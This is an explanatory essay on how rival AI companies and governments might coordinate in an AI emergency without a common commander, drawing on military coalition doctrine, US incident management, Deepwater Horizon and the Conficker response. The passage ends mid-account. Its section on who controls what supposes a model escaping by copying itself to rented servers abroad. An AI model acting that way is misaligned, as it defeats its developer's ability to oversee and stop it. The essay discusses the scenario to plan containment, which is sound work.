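# Unity of effort without unity of command among rival AI companies and governments

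## What is unity of effort, and why would an AI crisis have no single commander?

Unity of effort is coordination towards common objectives by actors who need not belong to the same organisation or chain of command. The term comes from military writing, which also uses a stricter term, unity of command, to mean that all forces act under one commander with authority to direct them towards a common purpose. An army can usually have both, but the organisations that would have to respond to an AI emergency cannot, because nobody commands all of them. They include frontier AI companies, or labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the most capable general-purpose models; the firms that rent out the computers; several regulators; and governments that distrust one another. The labs also compete for the same customers.

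Soldiers cope with the unexpected partly because they know what their commander is trying to achieve. Rival companies and governments have no common superior, but they might agree on a similar shared intent, meaning a purpose and the acts that follow from it. Whether they could agree on one before a crisis, and would honour it once it required sacrifices, depends a good deal on how much the military version relies on having a superior.

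### Command, effort and intent in military doctrine

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), its main manual on fighting, lists unity of command among nine principles of war. The argument for it there is comparative. Cooperation may produce coordination, but giving one commander the required authority is "the most effective way to achieve unity of effort", and spreading responsibility around breeds misunderstanding under the stress of combat. Unity of effort is therefore the end and unity of command the preferred means. The manual then makes a concession: in joint, interagency and multinational work there are situations where "the commander does not directly control all organizations". Commanders then have to seek unity of effort through collaboration with forces outside their own command structure. (The Army brought out a newer edition in March 2025, as Maxwell (2025), in *Army FM 3-0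 (March 2025)*, noted.)

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) contains a similar concession. A single commander is traditionally responsible for a campaign and can expect to control the military assets allotted to it. But when soldiers work alongside civilian bodies, much of what the commander needs belongs to other actors "who often have their own separate aims". The commander still has to form an intent and set a direction, but these may have to be "communicated to and negotiated with other stakeholders rather than being simply directed".

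The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unified Action Armed Forces (UNAAF)* (2001) warned American officers not to equate interagency coordination with military command and control, because agencies differ in their goals, procedures and ways of making decisions. It also called unity of command "central to unity of effort", so it appears to have regarded coordination without command as second best. National Defense University course material for senior officers recommends that approach for dealing with allies: "Strive toward unity of effort, not unity of command". The same slide notes that every nation acts on its own interests.

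Two further terms explain how a military chain of command works when its orders no longer fit events. Mission command is NATO's philosophy of command, in which commanders plan centrally, tell subordinates what they must achieve and why, and let them decide how. Armies took the idea largely from nineteenth-century Prussian practice. Commander's intent, which makes this possible, is a superior's short statement of the purpose and the desired end state. NATO prescribes no format for it but expects it to cover purpose and objectives. The purpose matters most because it lets a force continue without further orders when the plan fails, and exploit an opening when things go better than expected. Suppose a unit ordered to hold a bridge so that the enemy cannot cross a river discovers a shallow ford a mile upstream. An officer who knows the purpose of the order will send someone to watch the ford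 instead of guarding only the bridge.

Mission command is a way of exercising command, although it can appeal to people thinking about rival companies because it can sound like a way to do without commanders. According to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the Army's revised manual brought back the term "command and control" and presented mission command as the Army's approach to it. In that manual, command and control means authority and direction "by a properly designated commander", so subordinates have only the freedom that a commander grants them and can take back.

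### What a superior does for an intent

Inside a hierarchy, a superior does four things that make a few sentences of intent usable.

The superior commander writes the intent without putting it to a vote. Under NATO doctrine, the commander derives it from an analysis of the mission, and the staff then use it to develop courses of action. A single author can choose one priority over another, and can keep the text short because it does not have to accommodate anybody's objections.

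The superior also settles what the statement means, because a short statement leaves gaps that two competent people will sometimes fill differently. NATO relies on a superior even when commanders of equal standing work together directly. In what it calls a supported/supporting interrelationship, one commander is responsible for the main objective and the others help. A common superior sets up the relationship, defines its scope and priorities, and "has to resolve any conflict of interest" between the parties.

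A commander's power to replace subordinates who ignore the intent is already weaker in an alliance than in a single army. NATO places an "absolute responsibility" on subordinates to act on the intent, and a higher commander can take back authority that he or she has delegated. A national army can also dismiss the officer, but a NATO commander generally cannot, because nations keep full command of the troops they lend to the alliance, including discipline.

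Finally, the superior answers for those who act on the intent in good faith. NATO commanders are supposed to exercise as little control as the mission allows "while retaining responsibility for their actions", meaning their subordinates' actions, and to accept that mistakes will happen. If a lieutenant demolishes a bridge on a reasonable reading of the intent and turns out to be wrong, the superior is responsible. Without that protection, stating the intent would achieve nothing, because subordinates would protect their careers by waiting for explicit orders.

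Some of these four functions survive better than others among equals. Anyone can still draft a shared intent and circulate it, but each signatory can demand changes, and vague wording is the easiest way to collect signatures. The power to settle what the intent means disappears unless the parties appoint an arbiter. If two AI companies disagree about whether an event counts as losing control of a model, neither company's reading outranks the other's. The power to replace people also disappears. No chief executive can dismiss a competitor's chief executive, and although a government can punish firms on its own soil, it has no such control over another great power.

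An AI crisis would also have no commander to take responsibility for each participant's decisions. A company that suspends a profitable service over what turns out to be a false alarm bears the loss itself and has to defend the decision to its shareholders and perhaps in court. No higher authority can declare that the decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. The lack of such an authority probably does the most damage in the first hours of a crisis, when the evidence is thin and delay looks like the safe choice.

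Trust might fill some of these gaps. NATO treats mutual trust as a condition of mission command, and says that trust grows out of shared experience and a common culture within the force. Engineers at competing labs have some shared experience and culture, since they read the same research and often change employers. The American and Chinese governments have much less.

Major Garrett Chandler, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that unity of effort should replace unity of command on the Army's list of nine principles of war. The other eight are things to achieve, he writes, while unity of command is only a means. He also argues that making coordination the commander's job gives everyone else an excuse not to talk to their neighbours. His main example is the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War. Major General Ulysses Grant needed to get his army across the Mississippi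 south of the Confederate stronghold at Vicksburg, but the only ships were north of it and belonged to the Navy. Rear Admiral David Porter, who commanded them, wanted the river open. Neither man could give the other orders, but they made a plan together. Porter's ships ran past the city's guns in April 1863 and ferried the troops across, and Vicksburg surrendered in July.

Vicksburg shows that two commanders can act as one without a superior on the spot, but it is weaker evidence about rivals. Both men served the same government, fought the same enemy, and answered ultimately to Abraham Lincoln, who could have removed either of them. Each needed something that only the other could supply, and neither stood to lose a war or a market by helping. Chandler acknowledges that the two battalions in his other example, on either side of a boundary between larger formations, probably share a commander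 at some level. AI companies in different countries have no shared commander at any level. The case supports the narrower claim that complementary assets and an obvious common goal can achieve much of what a commander would. AI companies and governments certainly have complementary assets.

### Who controls what in an AI crisis

An AI crisis is an event in which an AI system, or somebody using one, threatens serious harm so quickly that several organisations must act before they can complete their ordinary procedures. A model might escape its developer's control, for instance by copying itself to outside servers. Thieves might take a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which amount to the model itself. Or an attacker might use AI to break into computer systems in a dozen countries at once. All of these involve computing capacity, the chips and powered data centres on which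 models train and run.

| Actor | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The weights, customers' access to the model, and the best knowledge of how it behaves | Reach over copies on other people's machines; powers of search or arrest |
| Cloud providers | Computing capacity: they can cut off a customer or shut down a machine | Knowledge of what a customer's model is doing; any hold on hardware they do not own |
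| National governments | Legal force over people and firms on their territory; intelligence about foreign actors | Close knowledge of the model; legal authority abroad |
| Regulators | Duties on companies to report and disclose information | The staff and tools to stop a running system themselves |
| Other states | Their own territory, firms and data centres | Control over a foreign developer; often, any early warning |

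The rows overlap. Google both develops models and runs a large cloud business. A regulator is part of its government but often has its own statute and its own view of its role. And some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, after which nobody controls access to them.

One actor can end some AI emergencies alone. For example, if a model misbehaves inside a data centre that its developer owns, and no copy has left, the developer can switch it off. One actor may not be enough once an emergency spans two rows of the table.

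If a model copies itself to rented servers abroad, its developer knows what the model's activity looks like but has no control over the servers. The cloud provider can shut them down in minutes, but it sees only a paying customer running a heavy workload and has no particular reason to be suspicious. The developer's government can order companies at home to help, but its warrants don't apply abroad. The country where the servers are located has the legal power to seize them but may be the last to hear about the problem.

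Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because a company cannot cancel them as it can a stolen password. They are a file of numbers that the thief can run on any sufficiently powerful hardware for as long as they keep it. Intelligence agencies may be the only ones able to find out who has the file. If the thief is a foreign government, or is protected by one, that government alone has legal power over the hardware and is the actor least inclined to use it.

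In the cyberattack, suppose the attacker is renting a lab's model through an ordinary account. If the lab closes the account, the attacker opens one with a competitor or switches to a model whose weights are public, and the first lab can no longer see the attack. Defenders are unlikely to stop it unless several labs act together with the firms whose software needs repair and the governments whose networks are under attack.

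No actor in the table can contain all three cases, because in each one something essential is in another company or another country. A powerful government could compel every developer and cloud provider within its reach, which would help a great deal in a crisis that stayed within its borders.

### Four degrees of working together

When companies and governments promise to "cooperate" in an emergency, they can mean at least four arrangements, which differ in how much each party gives up. A stolen model running on the machines of two cloud providers in different countries illustrates the differences.

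Deconfliction means sharing enough about one's movements and plans to avoid harming or obstructing others, without acting jointly. For example, an intelligence agency quietly watching one of the servers, hoping to identify the thief, might ask the provider to leave it running until Friday. The two can have different goals, and even hostile armies can deconflict. NATO acknowledges that deconfliction is often the most a commander can get from bodies outside the command structure.

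Coordination goes further, in that the parties exchange information and adjust their plans in response, while each keeps the final say over what it does. The developer sends both providers a description of the model's typical activity, and they divide the search. NATO has a formal version called coordinating authority, whose holder can require the parties to consult but "does not have the authority to compel agreement". If discussion fails, the holder refers the matter to a higher authority, which is not possible for companies and states without a common superior.

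NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2019), the previous edition of the alliance's manual, attributed the difficulty of achieving unity of effort to the variety of actors, the lack of command arrangements between them and their differing views of the objective. It said that sometimes only "harmonization of effort" is possible, which involves goodwill, common planning, an agreed division of responsibilities, knowledge of what the others can and cannot do, and respect for their autonomy. Competing companies could achieve most of this modest list, and an agreed division of responsibilities alone would help a lot on the first night of a crisis.

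In joint action, the parties carry out one plan whose parts depend on each other. Both providers cut off the stolen model at the same hour, because if only one did, the thief would move everything to the other. Each now runs the risk of acting when its partner does not, which coordination did not involve. NATO observes that synchronised action often requires the forces involved to "agree and commit, in advance" to what they will do.

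Command removes that risk because one authority orders both providers to act, rather than leaving the choice to them, and can punish a refusal. No such authority exists when the providers are in two countries.

Unity of effort covers coordination and joint action, the two arrangements in which the parties pursue a common objective while staying independent. Shared intent matters most for joint action, because each party has to rely on the others to do their part. A promise of coordination, such as a lab's agreement to share information about threats, is easy to mistake for a promise of joint action, such as an agreement to switch something off.

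NATO notes that synchronised action takes a good deal of staff planning and rehearsal, and does not give a commander the greatest agility. Adjusting to one another as events unfold is quicker and more flexible, but people who act on their own without the full picture may hit their own side. The AI equivalent of friendly fire might be a cloud provider that finds a runaway model on its servers and immediately wipes the machines, destroying the logs that the developer needed to trace the other copies. A line in an agreement telling providers to save the logs first would take almost no effort. Working this out during the crisis would require the right engineer at the provider to reach the right engineer at the lab before anyone wiped the machines.

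## How do military coalitions act together when no one commands everyone?

States that go to war together face a milder form of the problem. They usually agree on the enemy, but each army answers to its own government. Coalitions deal with this by appointing a shared commander. The contributing governments decide how much authority to give the commander and on what conditions, and they can take it back.

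### Who commands in a coalition

*The Army in Multinational Operations* (U.S. Army, 2024) describes three basic command structures. In an integrated structure, a single commander leads a staff from all the member nations, and staffs are multinational at several levels of headquarters. NATO's headquarters in Europe works this way. In a lead nation structure, one country supplies the commander and most of the staff, while the others send liaison officers and some planners. In a parallel structure, nobody holds overall command, and the national leaders coordinate among themselves. The Army likes this structure least because it has no single commander.

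Real coalitions often mix the three. Britain provides about 60 per cent of the staff of NATO's rapid reaction corps, so Britain looks like a lead nation, but officers from other countries hold many of the senior posts. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American general Norman Schwarzkopf led the Western contingents, and Prince Khalid bin Sultan of Saudi Arabia led the Arab ones. Hope (2008), in *Unity of Command in Afghanistan*, considers this divided command a success because Schwarzkopf acted as supreme commander in practice, but he adds that a short war with limited aims hid whatever problems there were. Wilson (2005), in *The Unsolved Mystery of Coalition Command and Control*, considers it a serious weakness. The two staffs had to meet every day to keep their plans aligned, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel partly in the hope of splitting the Arab contingents from the Western ones.

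The country with the most troops is the obvious candidate to lead a coalition, but the Multinational Interoperability Council's *The Lead Nation Concept in Coalition Operations* (2000) makes political acceptability to the other members the overriding condition. A country with ties to one side of a regional conflict may be the wrong choice even if it meets every other condition. The council consisted of six countries that work together closely: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States. France still entered a formal reservation to the definition of a lead nation, because it wanted to allow a group of nations to lead.

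### What a government hands over

According to the U.S. Army, a multinational operation has two chains of command, whatever its structure. One runs through the coalition's headquarters, and the other from each contingent to its own capital. A government that contributes troops keeps full command of them but gives the coalition commander a defined portion of its authority, a step soldiers call transfer of authority.

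Governments can give a coalition commander different levels of authority over their troops. A commander with operational command can give the troops new missions and can split them up and regroup them. A commander with operational control can direct them only to specified tasks, usually within limits of function, time or place, and cannot split up the unit. In NATO's current doctrine, operational command lets the alliance's top general in Europe use a force anywhere in his assigned area, while operational control confines him to the plan that the member governments approved. Tactical command and tactical control give still less authority, roughly the power to direct a particular task on the spot.

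Suppose a country lends a coalition a battalion under operational control to guard an airport. The coalition commander can direct how the battalion guards the airport, but cannot detach one of its companies to reinforce a town fifty miles away without asking that country's government.

Governments usually grant a coalition commander operational control of their forces, according to *Command and Control in Coalition Operations*, a paper by Davis, a Canadian colonel. They also tend not to expand that authority once an operation is under way. Davis cites a survey of NATO armies that found no peace support mission in which a government had changed the terms during the mission. A commander therefore has to work with the authority that governments agreed to before anyone knew what the operation would involve.

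### Caveats and the red card

A caveat is a limit that a participant places on what its own people or assets may be asked to do in a joint operation. The most obvious kind forbids troops to leave their sector. *NATO at War* (Auerswald and Saideman, 2014) lists many others. Some contingents could use force only in defence, and some could not operate at night, in snow, or alongside particular allies. In Iraq after the 2003 invasion, Japanese troops were not allowed to secure their own perimeter and had to rely on the Dutch, while the rules for a Thai battalion kept it inside its camp.

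Caveats cover situations that a government foresees. For other situations, each contingent has a senior national officer who can refuse an order from the coalition commander, for instance because it looks illegal, reckless or contrary to the national interest. This is called playing the red card. An officer who is unsure can call home first, which may take hours or days. Even the mutual defence clause in NATO's founding treaty leaves the decision with each government. Saideman and Auerswald point out in *Comparing Caveats* that a member must help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which could be very little.

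Commanders can plan around limits they know about, so NATO asks contingents to declare their caveats early. But some caveats are unwritten, and Saideman and Auerswald found that allies might learn of these only when events exposed them. Officers also told the two researchers about "soft caveats", which units impose on themselves because they fear a political row at home.

A government can also restrict its contribution without issuing a caveat. In 1999 the United States sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania, which borders Kosovo, but never authorised their use in Kosovo. NATO's commanders had thought them the best weapon available against Serbian ground forces.

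A caveat restricts troops only to the extent that their government can see what they are doing. Colonel Roger Housen commanded the Belgian contingent in Afghanistan in 2003 and 2004. Part of his job was to collect heavy weapons from Afghan factions in the dangerous Panjshir Valley, but Belgium's caveats confined his soldiers to Kabul airport and the coalition's headquarters. No other country would provide an escort, and the Belgian defence minister refused to make an exception. Housen took his soldiers to the valley anyway. According to Auerswald and Saideman, the Belgian government could not monitor him and would have found out only if someone had died.

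NATO tolerates caveats and opt-outs because it decides by consensus, and if every member had to take part in every operation, the reluctant ones would oppose most of them. A coalition that abolished caveats might get a smaller force, or no mandate to act, instead of the same force with fewer restrictions.

### Caveats in Afghanistan

The best evidence on caveats comes from the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, which at one time or another included troops from about fifty countries. Its commanders had to work around 50 to 80 known restrictions and an unknown number of unwritten ones. Saideman and Auerswald conducted about 85 interviews with officers and officials, and compared the sixteen countries that had more than 500 troops there in December 2009. They rated each country's caveats from tight to loose, mainly by where its troops could go and whether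 they could take the offensive.

| Government | Tight | Medium | Medium, later loose | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of parties | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | | Denmark |
| Presidential, or one party in office | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

Saideman and Auerswald trace caveats to who has to agree before troops can go. In a coalition government several parties must consent, and the least enthusiastic can demand conditions, which become caveats. These tend to last, because changing them means reopening the bargain. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, has no such partners to satisfy, so the caveats depend largely on that leader or on the general to whom the leader delegates the decision. Leaders who care most about the result of the mission impose fewer caveats than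 those who worry more about how their soldiers behave. Saideman and Auerswald argue that this explanation fits the evidence better than differences in public opinion, national military culture or the threat each country faced. Their later book, *NATO in Afghanistan*, draws on more than 250 interviews and reaches a similar conclusion.

Canada's experience in Afghanistan shows how much one person can affect the freedom a country gives its commanders. In 2004 Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, who led NATO's effort in Kabul, sometimes waited 24 hours or more for Ottawa to approve a risky operation, and on a few occasions had to look for another country's troops instead. Another Canadian, General Rick Hillier, commanded the entire NATO force that year but could not overrule the colonel in charge of the Canadian contingent without telephoning Ottawa. Hillier became head of the Canadian armed forces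 in 2005, and Canadian commanders in Afghanistan soon had wide freedom to act first and explain afterwards.

The pattern in the table is suggestive but less tidy than it looks. Turkey had a coalition government only until 2002, before NATO took charge of the force, so it arguably belongs in the lower row. Moving it there would narrow the gap. Canada had minority governments from 2004, which should have meant more bargaining and more caveats. Saideman and Auerswald reply that the Canadian opposition parties were too divided to impose caveats. That is plausible, but a comparison of only sixteen countries becomes weak if many of them need special explanations. The narrower claim, that limits on soldiers abroad often come from bargains among politicians at home, seems well supported.

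Those bargains limited how far troops could help one another. In the spring of 2006 rioters in Meymana, in the north-west, attacked a Norwegian reconstruction team, which called for help. The most important contingent nearby was German, but its caveats barred it from leaving its area. The British, who were moving into Helmand in the far south, sent an emergency force, but a senior American general told Auerswald and Saideman that "it was a near thing".

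Caveats also shifted danger onto the countries that had the fewest. By the end of 2009, Denmark, Estonia and Canada had lost the most soldiers in proportion to their populations, and officers from the more exposed contingents had begun calling some of the others "rations-consumers". Saideman and Auerswald also report a judgement that caveats and troop shortages together eased the pressure on the insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its troop numbers in 2009, though it is hard to say how much of that was due to caveats alone.

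### Vicksburg, 1863

Grant and Porter's plan at Vicksburg involved no transfer of authority. Their aims were complementary, and the order of events also helped keep them to the plan. Porter had warned Grant that once his gunboats had gone downstream past the city's guns, they could not expect to get back up against the current. Once they were past the guns, his squadron's best way out was for Grant to cross the river and take Vicksburg from the land side, as Grant intended. Neither man needed a superior to enforce the plan halfway through, because the first step had made it hard to abandon. The plan was also simple, and the two men who made it could talk to each other. These conditions would not transfer easily to fifty contingents over ten years.

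### Doullens and Beauvais, 1918

The French and British armies fought on the Western Front for more than three years under separate commanders. In March 1918 a German offensive threatened to separate the two armies. On 26 March, at Doullens in northern France, the two governments gave the French general Ferdinand Foch the task of coordinating their armies. On 3 April, at Beauvais, they and the Americans expanded his authority to include "the strategic direction of military operations".

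The Beauvais agreement, whose text Davis reproduces, left each national commander in tactical control of his own army and let him appeal to his government if he thought Foch's instructions endangered that army. The appeal clause probably made the agreement possible, since no government would have let a foreigner risk its whole army without recourse. Because the clause covered only danger to the army, and a commander had to persuade his own political leaders that the danger existed, it was ordinarily easier to do as Foch asked.

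Foch still had to bargain. General John Pershing, the American commander, wanted to keep his troops together until an independent American army was ready, which he expected in 1919. The French and British wanted them at the front at once. According to Hope, the allies accepted that the Americans would keep their national identity, and Pershing let some of his divisions serve under French command in the meantime. Foch's July memorandum became the basis for the coordinated offensives that defeated Germany that autumn. He compared himself to the leader of an orchestra and said anyone who would not play when he raised his baton should stay away from the concert. Pershing, who had resisted him more than most, later wrote that he did not think unity of action was possible without a supreme commander.

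### Afghanistan from 2006

In Afghanistan the allies ended up with two chains of command in the same places. The United States had led its own operation, Enduring Freedom, against al-Qaeda and the Taliban since 2001. NATO took over the separate security force in Kabul in 2003, expanded it region by region, and by the end of 2006 was responsible for the ground war across the country. The NATO force took its orders from Europe, through a headquarters in the Netherlands. But the American command in Tampa, Florida, kept control of much that the force depended on: air support and surveillance, the training of the Afghan army, most special operations and relations with Pakistan.

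Hope, a Canadian colonel who had led a battle group in Kandahar during the handover, described what followed. NATO's operations relied on Afghan battalions, but the Americans assigned those battalions, mostly to American units. NATO officers could not work at the centre that allocated aircraft because it was in Qatar, which had no agreement on the status of NATO personnel. NATO soldiers sometimes blundered into secret American missions, and had to live among villagers the missions had angered.

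The arrangement lasted because the allies distrusted each other. The United States feared that NATO would constrain it, so it was reluctant to give the alliance the missing functions. The other allies feared that the Americans would pull their troops into missions they had no say in, so they attached heavy caveats to how their troops could be used. Each side's precautions gave the other a reason to keep its own. Hope thought the result was helping the Taliban, and wanted a single commander for the whole war, under NATO's supreme commander in Europe. He was advocating this change, but he conceded that soldiers usually coordinated the overlapping operations well. The Americans moved partway toward his proposal in October 2008, when they put most of their forces in the country under the American general who already led the NATO force.

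### Pristina, 1999

NATO's bombing campaign against Serbia ended in June 1999, and its troops prepared to enter Kosovo as peacekeepers. On 12 June a Russian unit that had been serving in Bosnia moved to take control of the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander in Europe, worried that Russia would claim a sector of its own. According to Auerswald and Saideman, he ordered the leading British troops to block the runways so that the Russians could not fly in reinforcements. Wilson describes the order as one to make the Russians withdraw.

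James Blunt, the British officer at the front of the column, questioned the order. His superior, General Sir Mike Jackson, backed him and told Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Clark appealed to the head of the British armed forces, who would not overrule Jackson, and the British did not block the runways. Clark later wrote that such refusals were normal and that everyone understood nations could override a coalition's orders at any time.

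Jackson was using the same national right to refuse that left the Norwegians at Meymana in danger and waiting for help. At Pristina, it let an officer close to the scene stop an order to block the runways, which might have led to shooting between nuclear powers, though nobody can know whether it would have. Without that right, he would have had to choose between obedience and mutiny. Russian troops later served in the peacekeeping operation, and Davis thought their presence gave some balance to a force dominated by the West.

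### Can a coalition do without a single commander?

Those who think unity of effort can suffice start from what is politically possible. Chandler's Modern War Institute article uses Vicksburg to make this case. Davis argues that coalition commanders seldom get enough authority for true unity of command, so they need to be good at building consensus. Davis's example of formal command failing to produce agreement is the 1956 British and French invasion of the Suez Canal zone, in which French forces served under British commanders in an integrated structure. The French general André Beaufre found that he could not act on his own government's instructions, while British headquarters gave orders directly to French units. He concluded that the model would not work where political difficulties were likely.

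One objection is that coalitions under pressure tend to move towards a single commander because coordination is too slow or too confused. Besides 1918, the usual evidence is North Africa. *The Evolution of the Combined Allied Headquarters in the North African Theater* (Morris, 2015) describes how General Dwight Eisenhower began the Tunisian campaign without a single commander for his ground forces or for his aircraft. A British general could coordinate the American, British and French troops but had no full authority over them. Eisenhower tried to coordinate them himself from Algiers, more than two hundred miles away, while the politics of French North Africa took up much of his time. In February 1943 the Germans attacked around the Kasserine Pass and inflicted more than six thousand American casualties. The British general Harold Alexander, who inspected the front during the battle, found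 units of three nationalities mixed up with "no policy and no plan". During the campaign Eisenhower appointed land and air commanders with operational control over the forces of all three nations, and he used the same approach in Europe the following year.

Morris attributes much of the later success to these changes, and the near-disaster at Kasserine makes that plausible. But the allies who centralised in 1918 and 1943 could see that their enemy was capable of beating them all. In Afghanistan the danger developed more slowly and affected some contributors more than others. The Americans took about two years to centralise even partly, and the other allies kept their caveats. At Pristina the danger came from the supreme commander's order itself, which created pressure against central command, and his authority failed within a few telephone calls.

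The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Davis quotes another officer, Anthony Rice, who cites the Beauvais agreement as proof that coalitions need unity of command. Davis replies that Foch's role was mainly to coordinate, and the agreement's text seems to support Davis. Foch gave strategic direction to armies that were not his, and their commanders could appeal over his head. In 1918 the allies gained a single plan, one person responsible for it, and a presumption that everyone would follow it. This arrangement fell short of command but went well beyond goodwill, and it is probably the most that sovereign participants will accept. Afghanistan suggests that coalitions struggle when their members accept less, though Vicksburg suggests that they can manage without any of it if the task is short and each party needs the other.

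### What allies have that rivals lack

Even this limited success depended on conditions that AI companies and rival governments mostly lack. Allies have a common enemy, and in 1918 French and British leaders both stood to lose the war if the Germans broke through. If one AI company loses control of a model, its competitors may suffer from the public reaction, but they may also gain its customers. The American and Chinese governments might each suspect the other of exaggerating an emergency to slow its rival down.

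Allies also train together. RisCassi (1993), the American general then commanding the combined American and South Korean forces, argued in *Principles for Coalition Warfare* that doctrine is the language in which a commander conveys intent, and that armies without a common doctrine have to improvise procedures on the battlefield. The Multinational Interoperability Council likewise considered training the best way to turn national units into an effective coalition force. Common doctrine and training don't remove the difficulties, however. Wilson notes that after fifty years of trying to standardise, NATO members still lacked secure communications with one another during the Kosovo campaign. RisCassi also observed that nobody had ever attacked the two coalitions that had prepared most thoroughly, in Western Europe and South Korea, so their preparations remained untested. Most other coalitions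 had formed hurriedly in a crisis, as a coalition of AI companies and governments probably would.

NATO's members have a treaty, a permanent council where governments argue about strategy, and a headquarters whose officers use the same definitions of command. When Clark and Jackson disagreed at Pristina, both already knew which country the troops belonged to, who could refuse an order, and which official in London to call. No treaty obliges the American and Chinese governments, or the companies under their jurisdiction, to help one another in an AI emergency.

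## How have agencies and competing companies handled emergencies together?

Fire departments, police forces and environmental agencies often respond to the same emergency, each with its own boss and legal duties. American agencies have a standard way of working together without putting one of them in charge, and in 2010 they used it with an oil company that had caused a disaster. Competing companies have usually had to improvise, as Wall Street banks did in 1998 and computer security firms did in 2009.

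### How unified command works

The National Incident Management System gives American responders shared terms and procedures for everything from traffic accidents to major disasters. It grew out of a system that Californian firefighters began developing in the 1970s, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) course *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System*. FEMA published the first national version in 2004. A simple incident has one incident commander. When several agencies have legal responsibility for parts of an incident, they can instead form a unified command, in which their representatives set objectives together.

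FEMA lists "unity of command" and "unified command" as separate principles. In emergency management, unity of command means that each responder reports to only one supervisor, which is narrower than the military meaning. Under unified command, agencies share command at the top but keep a single chain of command below it, so the two principles are compatible.

Suppose a freight train derails between a town and a river and starts leaking chlorine. The fire department, the police and the state environmental agency each have legal duties there, so each sends one person to a joint command, authorised to commit its staff and money. The railway may join too, since it owns the wreck and must pay to remove it. Organisations that are only helping, such as a charity running a shelter, work with a liaison officer and don't join the command.

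The members first tell one another their priorities and legal limits, then agree on one list of objectives for the next operational period, usually 12 or 24 hours. In a chemical leak, the objectives might be to evacuate everyone within a mile downwind by six o'clock, stop the leak, and keep the chemical out of the river. The members' staff work out the tactics, check that there are enough people and equipment, and write an incident action plan, which every member must approve.

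The members then jointly choose one operations section chief to direct the work, often from the agency with the most to do. In an ordinary incident, FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006) has the chiefs of operations, planning, logistics and finance report to the incident commander. In a unified command, they report to the members jointly. If the operations chief at the derailment is a firefighter, the police officers on the roadblocks still take instructions from their own sergeant, but the sergeant bases those instructions on the firefighter's plan. Before the period ends, the members review what happened and set objectives for the next one.

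Members who disagree are supposed to keep talking until they reach a decision they can all accept, rather than vote. If that fails, they normally defer to the agency with legal responsibility for the matter. The fire chief would decide whether anyone enters the gas cloud, and the environmental official would decide what may go into the river. If the dispute continues, it goes to their superiors, and eventually to a mayor or governor. Short operational periods also help, because a member who gives way in the morning can raise the matter again that evening. Rival companies could copy the short periods and the single operations chief, but they have no one with a governor's authority to settle their disputes.

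### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven people. Oil poured from the well, a mile under water, for almost three months. The Coast Guard established a regional unified command on 23 April, and, according to IADC's *Unified Command*, it came to include the federal government, four Gulf states and BP. By 15 July, the day the oil stopped, the response involved about 44,000 people and more than 6,870 vessels, according to *Decision-making within the Unified Command*, a staff paper for the presidential commission on the spill.

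BP was part of the unified command because American law makes the company responsible for a spill pay for the clean-up and help carry it out. But the federal on-scene coordinator, a Coast Guard admiral, could give BP orders and override the states. Many state and local officials did not expect this, because in a hurricane the governors lead and the federal government supports them. The confusion made it slower to integrate them into the response.

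Above the coordinator was a National Incident Commander, Admiral Thad Allen. He left most practical decisions to the regional command posts, so he was not really a single commander of the response. Grist (2010), summarising the findings of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reported that Allen's staff mainly coordinated at the national level and dealt with politicians and the media.

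The government had the legal power to remove BP from the response, but BP and its contractors had the underwater robots, the drilling ships and the engineers who knew the well. When reporters asked Allen in May why he did not remove the company, he asked what he would replace it with. The same month, the Environmental Protection Agency gave BP a day to find a less toxic chemical for breaking up the oil. BP replied that it had no better option, and the agency settled for ordering it to use much less of the original chemical.

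The government gained more control once it had its own experts working on the well. Steven Chu, the energy secretary, brought in scientists from the national laboratories to check BP's plans. When BP closed a new cap over the well in July, the scientists worried that the pressure might force oil out through the surrounding rock. The government let BP keep it shut for only a day at a time while government scientists studied the readings.

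BP's position did the most damage to public information about the size of the leak. The first official estimate was 1,000 barrels a day. In late April the government raised it to 5,000. Grist reported that this figure came from a rough guess by a government scientist with no expertise in measuring such flows. Officials kept to it for about a month. Government scientists eventually concluded that the well had released about 62,000 barrels a day at the start.

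BP had a reason to prefer a low estimate of the flow, because federal fines for a spill depend on how many barrels escape. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress by giving false information about the flow. The government's own estimate was also badly wrong, so BP's dishonesty explains only part of the error. Officials had been giving joint press briefings with the company, which made it hard for them to look independent when the official figure was discredited, and they ended the joint briefings at the start of June. The mistake probably affected the engineering too. An attempt in late May to plug the well with heavy mud failed, most likely because the flow was much stronger than the official figure.

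### The Conficker worm, 2009

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows to at least five million machines. Its unknown author could command all of them at once, for example to send spam or attack other networks. Each infected machine used a formula to generate 250 web addresses a day and tried to contact them for orders. The author needed to register only one of the addresses to reach the machines. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could register the addresses first.

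Registering Conficker's addresses every day was too much for one company. The security firm FireEye had tried the same method against another network of infected computers in 2008 and ran out of money after about two weeks. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker addresses a day, largely at its own expense, and asking for help. Microsoft approached Neustar, which ran the addresses ending in .biz. Neustar asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its fees, and ICANN agreed.

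The main participants met in Atlanta on 3 February 2009, during an internet security conference. They agreed that researchers would produce each day's list of addresses, the registries (the companies and agencies that run endings such as .com) would block them, and ICANN would contact registries abroad. The group became known as the Conficker Working Group, and its members included the competing antivirus companies Symantec, McAfee, Kaspersky, Trend Micro and F-Secure.

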